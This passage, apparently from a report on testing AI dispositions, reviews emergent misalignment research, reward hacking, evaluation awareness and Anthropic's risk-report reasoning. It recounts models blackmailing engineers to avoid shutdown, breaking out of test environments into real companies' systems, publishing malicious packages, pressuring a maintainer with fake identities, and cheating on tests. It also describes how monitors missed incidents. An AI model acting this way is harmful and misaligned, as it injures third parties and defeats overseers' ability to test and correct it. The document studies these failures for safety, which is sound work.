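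Other results from Wang and colleagues make it harder to count this as a single fault. Ten features had strong but different effects. The toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature.

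*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a single fault. The researchers fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, and it misbehaved in 4.5 percent of answers. When they removed the direction in its internal activity associated with misbehavior, the rate fell to 1.3 percent. When they instead removed the corresponding direction found in another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on insecure code, the medical-advice model's rate rose to 15.3 percent. If the two copies had the same fault, a repair designed for one should not have made the other worse.

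Li and colleagues also found that the further a question was from the fine-tuning data, as measured inside the original model, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. A fault of this kind has no clear boundary, so a tester can't say where one fault ends and another begins.

Similar training data seems to produce similar internal changes. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text, by how much each contributed to the misaligned direction. Three of the top five were the same in all three copies. In a final test on just nine prompts, restoring the top five to their original behavior cut misbehavior from 51 to 13 percent in the finance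 model, but only from 39 to 23 percent in the medical one.

Deleting a faulty line of code produces the same program whenever it is done, but the effect of a fix to a model can also depend on its timing. Nadaf identified a small set of directions that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misbehavior from 27.7 percent to zero, although the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Blocking them only when the finished model was answering removed about a third of the misbehavior.

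### Cheating that spreads

Betley and colleagues deliberately trained models on harmful data that developers would normally try to avoid. Models can also learn to misbehave through reward hacking, as with calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. That behavior was specific enough to record in a bug tracker, but reward hacking can have wider effects.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts work from 2025 in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding exercises with loopholes. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny reproduced this spread from cheating to other misbehavior in Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran. As it learned to cheat, it also did worse on unrelated evaluations, including one in which it could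 frame a colleague for breaking the law. This decline did not occur in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

They then repeated the training with a prompt saying that cheating counted as aligned behavior in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. (Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the technique.) A bug report about the cheating would be identical for models trained with and without the prompt, even though those trained without it had a much larger problem.

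How far the misbehavior spreads also varies. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment on their main test, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The number of cheats therefore shows little about how much else in the model's behavior has changed.

### Failures that do behave like bugs

Many failures still resemble software bugs, in that each has a name, a trigger, a cause in training and a remedy. Sometimes nobody wrote down the relevant rule, and sometimes the training data fit both the intended rule and a similar one. Suppose a customer-service model should pass large refund requests to a manager, but every large request in its training data came from an angry customer. It may learn to pass on requests from angry customers instead, and then approve a $20,000 refund for a polite one. A tester who varies the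 amount and the customer's mood separately will find this, and adding examples of polite customers with large claims to the training data will probably fix it.

Some real cases come close to this. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow planted hints toward wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 70 percent of the answers it would otherwise have got right. Training it on 1,000 hinted questions with correct answers reduced this to 6 percent, below the original model's 26 percent. They could make this repair because they knew the trigger. They also tested a model fine-tuned on insecure code, but it had no identifiable trigger, so they had to use general safety data.

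Even emergent misalignment can look easy to fix. Wang and colleagues needed about 120 examples of secure code to reduce GPT-4o's misbehavior to 0.1 percent on their test. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single safety example can fully restore the safety a model lost in fine-tuning.

Developers can sometimes trace a model's misbehavior to a cause. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models would blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without tools that let the model act. Adding tool descriptions to the training tasks substantially reduced the misbehavior, even though the tasks did not require the tools.

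In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude research agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found that the research agents had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Each of the ten failures is a category with its own benchmark, so the result shows that developers can repair categories of behavior one at a time, but not that the models had ten separate faults. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

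The comparison with bugs fits less well when a model can state a rule but breaks it anyway because training rewarded breaking it. It fails when a model works out what testers are looking for and adapts. After a repair, that model might pass a retest either because the repair worked or because it learned to recognize the retest.

### Where the misbehavior goes after a repair

A repair can also hide misbehavior when the model has no such strategy. Dubiński and colleagues examined several ways of preventing or reversing emergent misalignment. They asked the usual test questions, then asked them again in a form that resembled the training data, for example by requesting the answer in a Python template.

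| Training | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, form resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code as 20 percent of the data | under 0.4 percent | 22.3 percent |
| GPT-4o, insecure code as 90 percent of the data | under 0.4 percent | 25.0 percent |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.41 percent |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near zero | 7.1 percent |

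Diluting the insecure code barely helped once the question looked like a coding task. Retraining on harmless chats worked much better, though not completely. The last row qualifies one of the original controls, because the innocent explanation seems to have confined GPT-4.1's misbehavior to contexts that resembled the training data. (GPT-4o showed only 0.3 percent in the same test.)

Inoculation prompting can make the behavior rare by default yet leave it easy to trigger, even with an instruction against it. GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on answers that matched Hitler's biography called themselves Hitler 31 percent of the time when the question used the distinctive format of the training data. When the training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in roleplay, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. Repeating that instruction after training brought the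 behavior back almost every time, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought it back in a substantial share of answers.

Kutasov and colleagues show that a repair can reduce misbehavior on a test without generalizing beyond it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to their tests, in which the assistant always resisted temptation, but misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the answers also explained the assistant's values. But training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. A dataset in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas matched the best test result with about 1/28 as much text, and did better in the audits.

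Later training can also undo an apparent success. Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to keep it from later leading to broader misalignment. The model seemed to have accepted the idea when it was tested with questions and debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

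### What a regression test shows

In regression testing, software teams keep the test that exposed a bug and rerun it with older tests after every change, to check that the bug has not returned and nothing else has broken. For a disposition, this can show that misbehavior has become rarer on the tested prompts, provided there are enough runs, but it can't show that the cause is gone, because all the repaired models in the table would pass a test that used only the usual questions.

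A bad repair can also score well on a regression test. One of He and colleagues' methods trained a 4-billion-parameter model away from its hint-following answers, and the model then followed the hints in only 0.6 percent of cases, the lowest rate of any method they tried on that model. But the rate was low because the model had practically stopped giving usable answers, and it answered only 0.7 percent of the hinted questions correctly.

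Repairing one behavior often damages related ones. *PatchBench* (2026) tested repairs that adjust a model's internal activity so that it refuses a particular harmful request. On one small model, the most forceful method scored 3.1 points higher than a more selective one on similar harmful requests, but 27.4 points lower on harmless requests that resembled them. The retest should therefore include similar harmless requests as well as variants of the original failure.

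Developers should also retest under conditions that resemble the suspected training cause, keep some tests hidden from whoever designs the repair, and rerun all the tests after any further training. Those with access to the model's internals can also check what a repair removed. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the misaligned directions, then measured how strongly those directions had to be reinforced to bring the misbehavior back. The edited model needed no more reinforcement than the original, so the edit had not removed anything the misbehavior depended on.

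### Counting behaviors, conditions and causes

If developers can't count faults, they can record classes of behavior, such as lying about tools or encouraging crime. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* uses this kind of classification when it attributes a group of security-test incidents to two alignment issues, one of which it calls motivated reasoning. Developers need to settle the definitions in advance, because splitting a class in two raises the count without changing the model. Since the count depends on how testers define the classes, nobody should use it in a formula for estimating remaining defects.

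Each class then needs a separate rate for each condition, because rates within a class can differ widely between environments. For the model in the first row of the table, an accurate entry would give an upper figure of 0.4 percent for ordinary questions and 22.3 percent for coding templates, rather than an average, which would not describe any user's experience.

Causes in training are the closest equivalent to software faults. A loophole in a coding exercise has a location, and engineers can close it. When Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of their exercises without loopholes, the models neither learned to cheat nor became more misaligned. But one cause can produce many behaviors, and removing it helps only if training restarts from a model that has not yet learned from it. A cause may also be an omission, such as the lack of tool use in Claude 4's safety training, and there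 is no obvious way to count everything a dataset lacks.

### Severity ratings and flaw reports

Severity ratings still work fairly well when misbehavior doesn't come as discrete faults. A rating such as "critical" describes the consequences of a failure, even if a bug tracker attaches it to a fault, and testers can rate consequences without locating a fault. Anthropic judged the severity of its 2026 security-test incidents largely by what the models did and how far they strayed from their assigned task.

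The severity rating has to include the conditions under which the model misbehaves and how often it does so. A model that misbehaves only when its answers go into a Python template may be a minor problem in a homework chatbot and a serious one in a coding tool. The software summary "no critical faults open" has no equivalent for models, because it implies a complete list of faults. A developer could replace the label "fixed" with a report that the rate fell from 22 percent to below 1 percent, giving the conditions, model version and number of runs.

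Flaw reports need even less adjustment. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy, so someone can report a flaw without knowing where it is in the model, or whether it has a location at all.

The reports are often hard to use for other reasons. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used categories that are hard to match across systems. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most systems request only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. FLARE-AI is the researchers' attempt at a common form, which can send one report to several developers and databases.

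A report about a disposition should also include the full context, the number of runs, and the number that went wrong, since a single screenshot doesn't show how often the model misbehaves.

Duplicate reports are still hard to handle. Developers can group reports of the same behavior under the same condition, and link groups they later trace to one cause in training. They should not merge the linked groups, because a repair may end one behavior and leave another. When Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on correct answers, every kind of misbehavior they measured declined, but some were still above their original level when the experiment ended.

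## When the model may know it is being tested: the cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

Retesting a repaired model, like almost all testing, assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. Testers rarely write this assumption down, and with ordinary software they seldom need to. The online shop's discount rule can't distinguish a tester's order from a customer's, so it prices both the same way. Speed or load may differ between testing and real use, but the program doesn't change its behavior because it is being tested.

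Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known exception in engineering. In a laboratory emissions test, the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software recognized the test from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

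A language model can detect a test without a programmed switch like Volkswagen's, because it reads everything in its context and tests are often recognizable. GPT-5.2, for example, labeled nearly all of OpenAI's traditional tests as evaluations. A model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, is called evaluation awareness. In two sets of incidents in 2026, models working on the open internet treated it as part of a test, a complication that Volkswagen's cars never posed.

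### Real systems in a supposed simulation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems. A fourth came to light in August. In each case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

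Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in four runs and took user data. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it recognized the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an exercise that had become impossible, but the command to quit didn't work, and the model then broke into a third party's machine.

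Anthropic first judged this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told something false and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of the test. Anthropic also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

In September, Anthropic withdrew most of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had meanwhile resampled the transcripts by cutting them at some point, editing what the model had seen, and letting it continue many times. When they restarted the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of reruns, although the single good run had made stopping look like a disposition. Anthropic isn't sure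 whether the model would have stopped later in the other reruns.

For Mythos 5, the evidence against an innocent mistake is stronger. Separate copies of the model, shown each tool result alone, judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had acknowledged this in its reasoning in about 1 percent of its steps. The researchers then reran the incident with added signs that the internet was real, placed just before the model committed to publishing the package. It wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of these reruns, up from about 11 percent without the signs, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, the same as before. If a false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made more difference. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet kept the model from publishing by that route, and in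 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated substitute.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually said when asked that the company was real, but it assumed that it had permission. Evidence that the setting was real did not change its behavior, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it engaged with the company's site from 69 to 23 percent. So knowing whether a model thinks its surroundings are real isn't enough to predict what it will do.

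### The Institute's 122 runs

The second set of incidents happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had connected its tests to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a similar exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, out of that model's 43 runs. The other run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

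Nine out of 43 is 21 percent. If the runs had been independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 10 to 35 percent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Separate test runs normally can't affect each other, but these could once the agents could write to the real internet.

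The conditions were also unusual. The Institute had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in released products. Errors in some prompts ruled out the intended solution, and the Institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. But the errors can't fully explain the behavior, since it also appeared in some runs with correct instructions. In August, the Institute said the evidence about what the model believed was mixed.

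Its later investigation is more critical of the model. When a long task outgrows the model's context, the software replaces the earlier record with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. When they separately asked the model about the situation, about four added pieces of evidence were enough to make it more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with 16 pieces added, it still attacked in every run. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 runs in 25.

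Anthropic found that when it reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. This may help explain those three runs, because an instruction in a summary is soon many turns back.

Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and Souly's team compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubt that a questionnaire can replace observing an agent. The result depends somewhat on the question's wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models, all of them Anthropic's.

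All these follow-up experiments were simulations, so a model that continued to attack may have recognized, correctly this time, that nobody would be hurt. The Institute left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because the model recognized simulations too often for the results to mean much. The remaining models presumably recognized them less often, but still did so sometimes.

### Why the newer models did better

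Anthropic and the Institute both found that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the models that followed it. They differ about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better alignment training contributed to the improvement, while the Institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized that they were being tested.

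Anthropic built its own simulated exercises and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. It also set coding tasks that a model couldn't complete without crossing the boundary of its test environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 percent | 56 percent |
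| Opus 4.7 | 22 percent | 48 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 percent | 35 percent |
| Mythos 5 | 82 percent | 59 percent |
| Opus 5 | 31 percent | 15 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 percent | 0 percent |

In the middle column, the two newest models did far better than Mythos 5 and slightly better than Opus 4.8, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In the last column, they have the lowest rates. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order, because the automated auditor that runs these scenarios tries to provoke misbehavior and its design affects the results.

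The case for training rests mostly on an experiment with Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version, partly because staff found the version without them more usable, and now calls that a mistake. To see what the tasks would have done, the researchers went back to a point midway through training, when the model's average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Training from there with more alignment tasks lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

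The two versions started from the same point, so this is good evidence that the training changed something. But the researchers measured the change in simulated scenarios, and the score would also have fallen if the extra tasks had taught the model to recognize a contrived impossible task and be careful with it.

The Institute's evidence that models recognize tests comes from reading their reasoning. Opus 5.5, a newer model than those in the table, produced no attacks for the Institute to analyze. Järviniemi and Souly's team thinks this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentions that it might be undergoing an alignment evaluation, a thought that generally leads models not to attack. They don't rule out a real effect of training.

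Some of Anthropic's results do separate the two explanations a little. The models in its simulated exercise took severely harmful actions only when they had decided that something about the situation was fake. The rate of harm is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{judges it fake}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{judges it fake})$$

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had lower values than Mythos 5 for both factors. Better training would ideally lower the second factor, since a lower value means the newer models more often behaved well even when they thought nothing was real. However, the Institute is concerned about models suspecting that their own conduct is being tested, and a model can believe its surroundings are simulated without suspecting this.

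Newer models do not always take fewer unsanctioned actions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took them more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This result is just as hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra may be more reckless than its predecessors or better at noticing that the targets are not real.

### Errors in both directions

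Suspicion of a test can push the measured rate either way. A model that thinks somebody is grading its conduct may behave better than it would in use. A model that thinks it is in a harmless exercise may behave worse. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, $p_s$ its rate of misbehavior in those runs and $p_n$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is $p_n + q(p_s - p_n)$. If $p_s$ and $p_n$ are the same in testing and in use, the error is

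$$r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{use}} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{use}})(p_s - p_n)$$

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90 percent of test runs and 5 percent of real tasks, and misbehaves 2 percent of the time when it suspects nothing. If suspicion makes it careful and lowers the rate to 0.1 percent, the measured rate will be 0.29 percent in testing and 1.9 percent in real use. If suspicion makes it careless and raises the rate to 20 percent, the measured rate will be 18.2 percent in testing and 2.9 percent in real use.

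The formula doesn't include the number of runs, so more runs would not correct the estimate. A million runs would establish the figure of 0.29 percent to within about 0.01 percentage points, but it would still be too low by a factor of more than six. The upper confidence bound has the same problem, because it bounds only the failure rate under test conditions. The tester also can't assume that the two effects cancel. They may cancel for one model and one scenario, but the average would then be accurate only by coincidence.

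The 2026 incidents are a good reason not to ignore misbehavior when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. In those incidents, models said the same thing while acting on the real internet, so $q_{\text{use}}$ in the formula is not zero. Anthropic's explanation, which is plausible, is that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake, which was true in those episodes.

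Järviniemi and Souly's team therefore recommends treating undesired behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such behavior seems like a good reason to investigate, but the 82 percent in the table can't be used to forecast how often it will occur in real use, because nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission.

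### Realism, reasoning and real use

One remedy is to make the test harder to recognize. OpenAI's replayed conversations do this well for ordinary chat, but an agent needs a whole working environment. In Anthropic's exercises, another model invents that environment, including messages from supposed people, and the messages sometimes read as though a language model had written them. A model that notices this can reasonably conclude that it is in a simulation. Realism also conflicts with containment. Access to the open internet was the most realistic feature of the Institute's tests, but it also let them reach real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring during the tests and tighter limits on access, which make the tests safer but probably also easier to recognize.

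Testers can also check a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. It did so especially often in scenarios on topics such as resisting shutdown, where a misleading result would do the most harm.

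However, a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it believes. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time, and 27 percent when they described its answer as a private note. Anthropic also uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19 percent of the steps where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tools produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. But the tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

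Even an accurate measure of a model's test awareness does not show how that awareness affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card (the report Anthropic publishes with a new model) for Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of that model's audit transcripts, a judge found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. The essay criticizes the card for giving almost no indication of which way the behavior changed, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a model that became more careful and one that became more reckless could both score 43 percent.

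A tester can measure the effect by changing the evidence about whether the situation is real and comparing the rates, as both organizations did by editing transcripts. The tester controls the evidence but not what the model believes, as with the metamorphic relation about being watched. An edited transcript also usually contains earlier steps toward the harmful act, sometimes taken by another model, and the model being tested may simply continue them.

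The remaining check is to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. This doesn't require anyone to know what the model believes, but it is possible only after the model has had the opportunity to do harm. An emissions researcher could rent a car and drive it, whereas most records of how people use a model are available only to its developer. Rare behavior may leave only a handful of cases to find among millions of records.

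### Searching logs for what tests missed

Anthropic tried to do that by scanning transcripts of its own tests. Such a search is also a test, with a sample (the transcripts included) and an oracle (whoever reads them). The scans missed the fourth incident because its transcripts were not in the sample. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Reading the 141,000 transcripts in the sample more carefully would not have helped. Staff noticed the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group.

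No one outside had reported the activity either, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected it. At the UK institute, the first warning came from security staff who noticed unusual data leaving a test system, not from the evaluation's results.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

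That is reassuring, but the four known incidents are a small check on the search. By the same calculation as for a judge that catches every known failure, finding all four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as $0.05^{1/4}$, or 47 percent. All four also came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would recognize other kinds of incident. Misbehavior that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second pass.

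A search can also fail because the reader misjudges the transcript. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterward, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it had caused. A search should therefore cover each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

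Log searches are a good source of test cases. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests. The strength of a search as evidence that nothing else happened depends on its measured sensitivity, meaning the share of incidents it finds. An old method from software testing can measure this: plant known errors and count how many the testers find. A developer could insert 300 invented incidents of varied kinds into its logs. If the search found them all, its sensitivity for incidents like those would be at least 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

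## What a clean result may claim: Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

When a search finds nothing, its report has to explain how thorough the search was. Security companies have a settled way of doing this for penetration tests, in which they try to break into a client's systems with the client's permission. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* requires testers to establish beforehand which network addresses they may attack. GuidePoint's *Pentest Report* (2024) dates its findings to November 6, 2023, and warns that the testers could not identify every problem. The findings show what an attacker with similar skill, resources and time could achieve. GuidePoint gives no assurance about later changes to the client's systems or newly discovered attack techniques. Armor's *Penetration Testing Supplemental Terms and Conditions* requires the customer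 to acknowledge that no assessment can detect all vulnerabilities.

GuidePoint's claim covers only attackers comparable to its own staff. A developer that releases a model wants to make a much broader claim, about how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the fullest attempt to argue for such a claim.

### From tests to a claim about the model

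The 186-page report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings mainly covers two models as of July 15, 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Under the report's definition, quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The computation need not be observable, so a model can be misaligned in this sense throughout a test that it passes.

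Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown severe misalignment that depends on context. "Severe" means that it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. The total risk is then

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i\,H_i\,U_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $i$ exists, $H_i$ the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This is true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, and is useful only if somebody can estimate the factors. Tests of dispositions mostly bear on $P_i$.

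For the second kind, Anthropic claims that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It offers four supporting claims, each with its own strength:

| Evidence | How likely Anthropic judges such misalignment on this evidence |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with deliberately misaligned training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
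| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

The first claim is that earlier models with similar training showed no severe pervasive misalignment. The strength of this track record as evidence depends on how closely the new models resemble the old ones, a difficulty Littlewood and Strigini raised about track records in 1993.

For the second claim, Anthropic had trained some models to misbehave broadly. Their misbehavior was easy to notice, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would produce misbehavior on that scale. It became less confident of this after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July. The experiments also provide little evidence about a model that learned to misbehave discreetly.

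The third claim is that a model that showed no sign of broad misbehavior during training is unlikely to misbehave broadly in use. The fourth relies on the pre-release tests. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines these tests, and that it has not inadvertently trained its models to do well on them. Mowshowitz is skeptical of both points. He notes that Claude raised the concern about inadvertent training in its own review of the assessment, and that Anthropic included this review in the report.

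### How much a clean assessment can contribute

The fourth claim depends on the chance that the assessment would have caught the misalignment. Let $\pi$ be the probability of misalignment before the assessment and $d$ the chance of detecting it if it exists. If a sound model always passes, the probability after a clean result is

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

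A clean result lowers a 10 percent probability to 1.1 percent if $d$ is 90 percent, but only to 5.3 percent if $d$ is 50 percent. Developers could estimate $d$ by giving their assessors deliberately misaligned models without telling them which models are misaligned. Catching ten out of ten would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that $d$ is at least 74 percent for models like those ten.

Several pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, which is how two "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely" might add up to "very unlikely". But this works only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks would each miss pervasive misalignment one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. Now add a 5 percent chance that the model can conceal its misbehavior from every check. The chance of missing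 it rises to

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 5.1 \text{ percent}$$

which is about 50 times as high. (These figures are invented.) Adding a fourth or fifth check of the same type would barely lower it.

Anthropic addresses this by also claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. In tests, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with these capabilities might also recognize the tests for them. He says Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

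### Misalignment that depends on context

The word "pervasive" makes the main claim easier to defend. Anthropic defines pervasive misalignment as occurring over a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough for both to miss. If tests are clean and the model cannot hide its misalignment, pervasive misalignment is improbable almost by definition. Most of what a tester would worry about is context-dependent, including the fine-tuned GPT-4o's misbehavior in Python templates.

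Anthropic makes a weaker claim about context-dependent misalignment than about pervasive misalignment, and makes it with less confidence. It claims that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is unlikely to exist. The supporting arguments are similar but weaker, because rarer behavior is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. This argument is sensible, but it concerns capability rather than disposition, so it will weaken as models improve.

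Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, because the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Misalignment of that kind would count as context-dependent even if it affected nearly everything the model does in real use and was absent only from tests.

Anthropic lists four limitations. Covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale, evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each could weaken a particular part of the argument. For instance, a sudden change with scale would make the track record of earlier models less reliable as evidence about newer ones.

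### From "very low" to "low"

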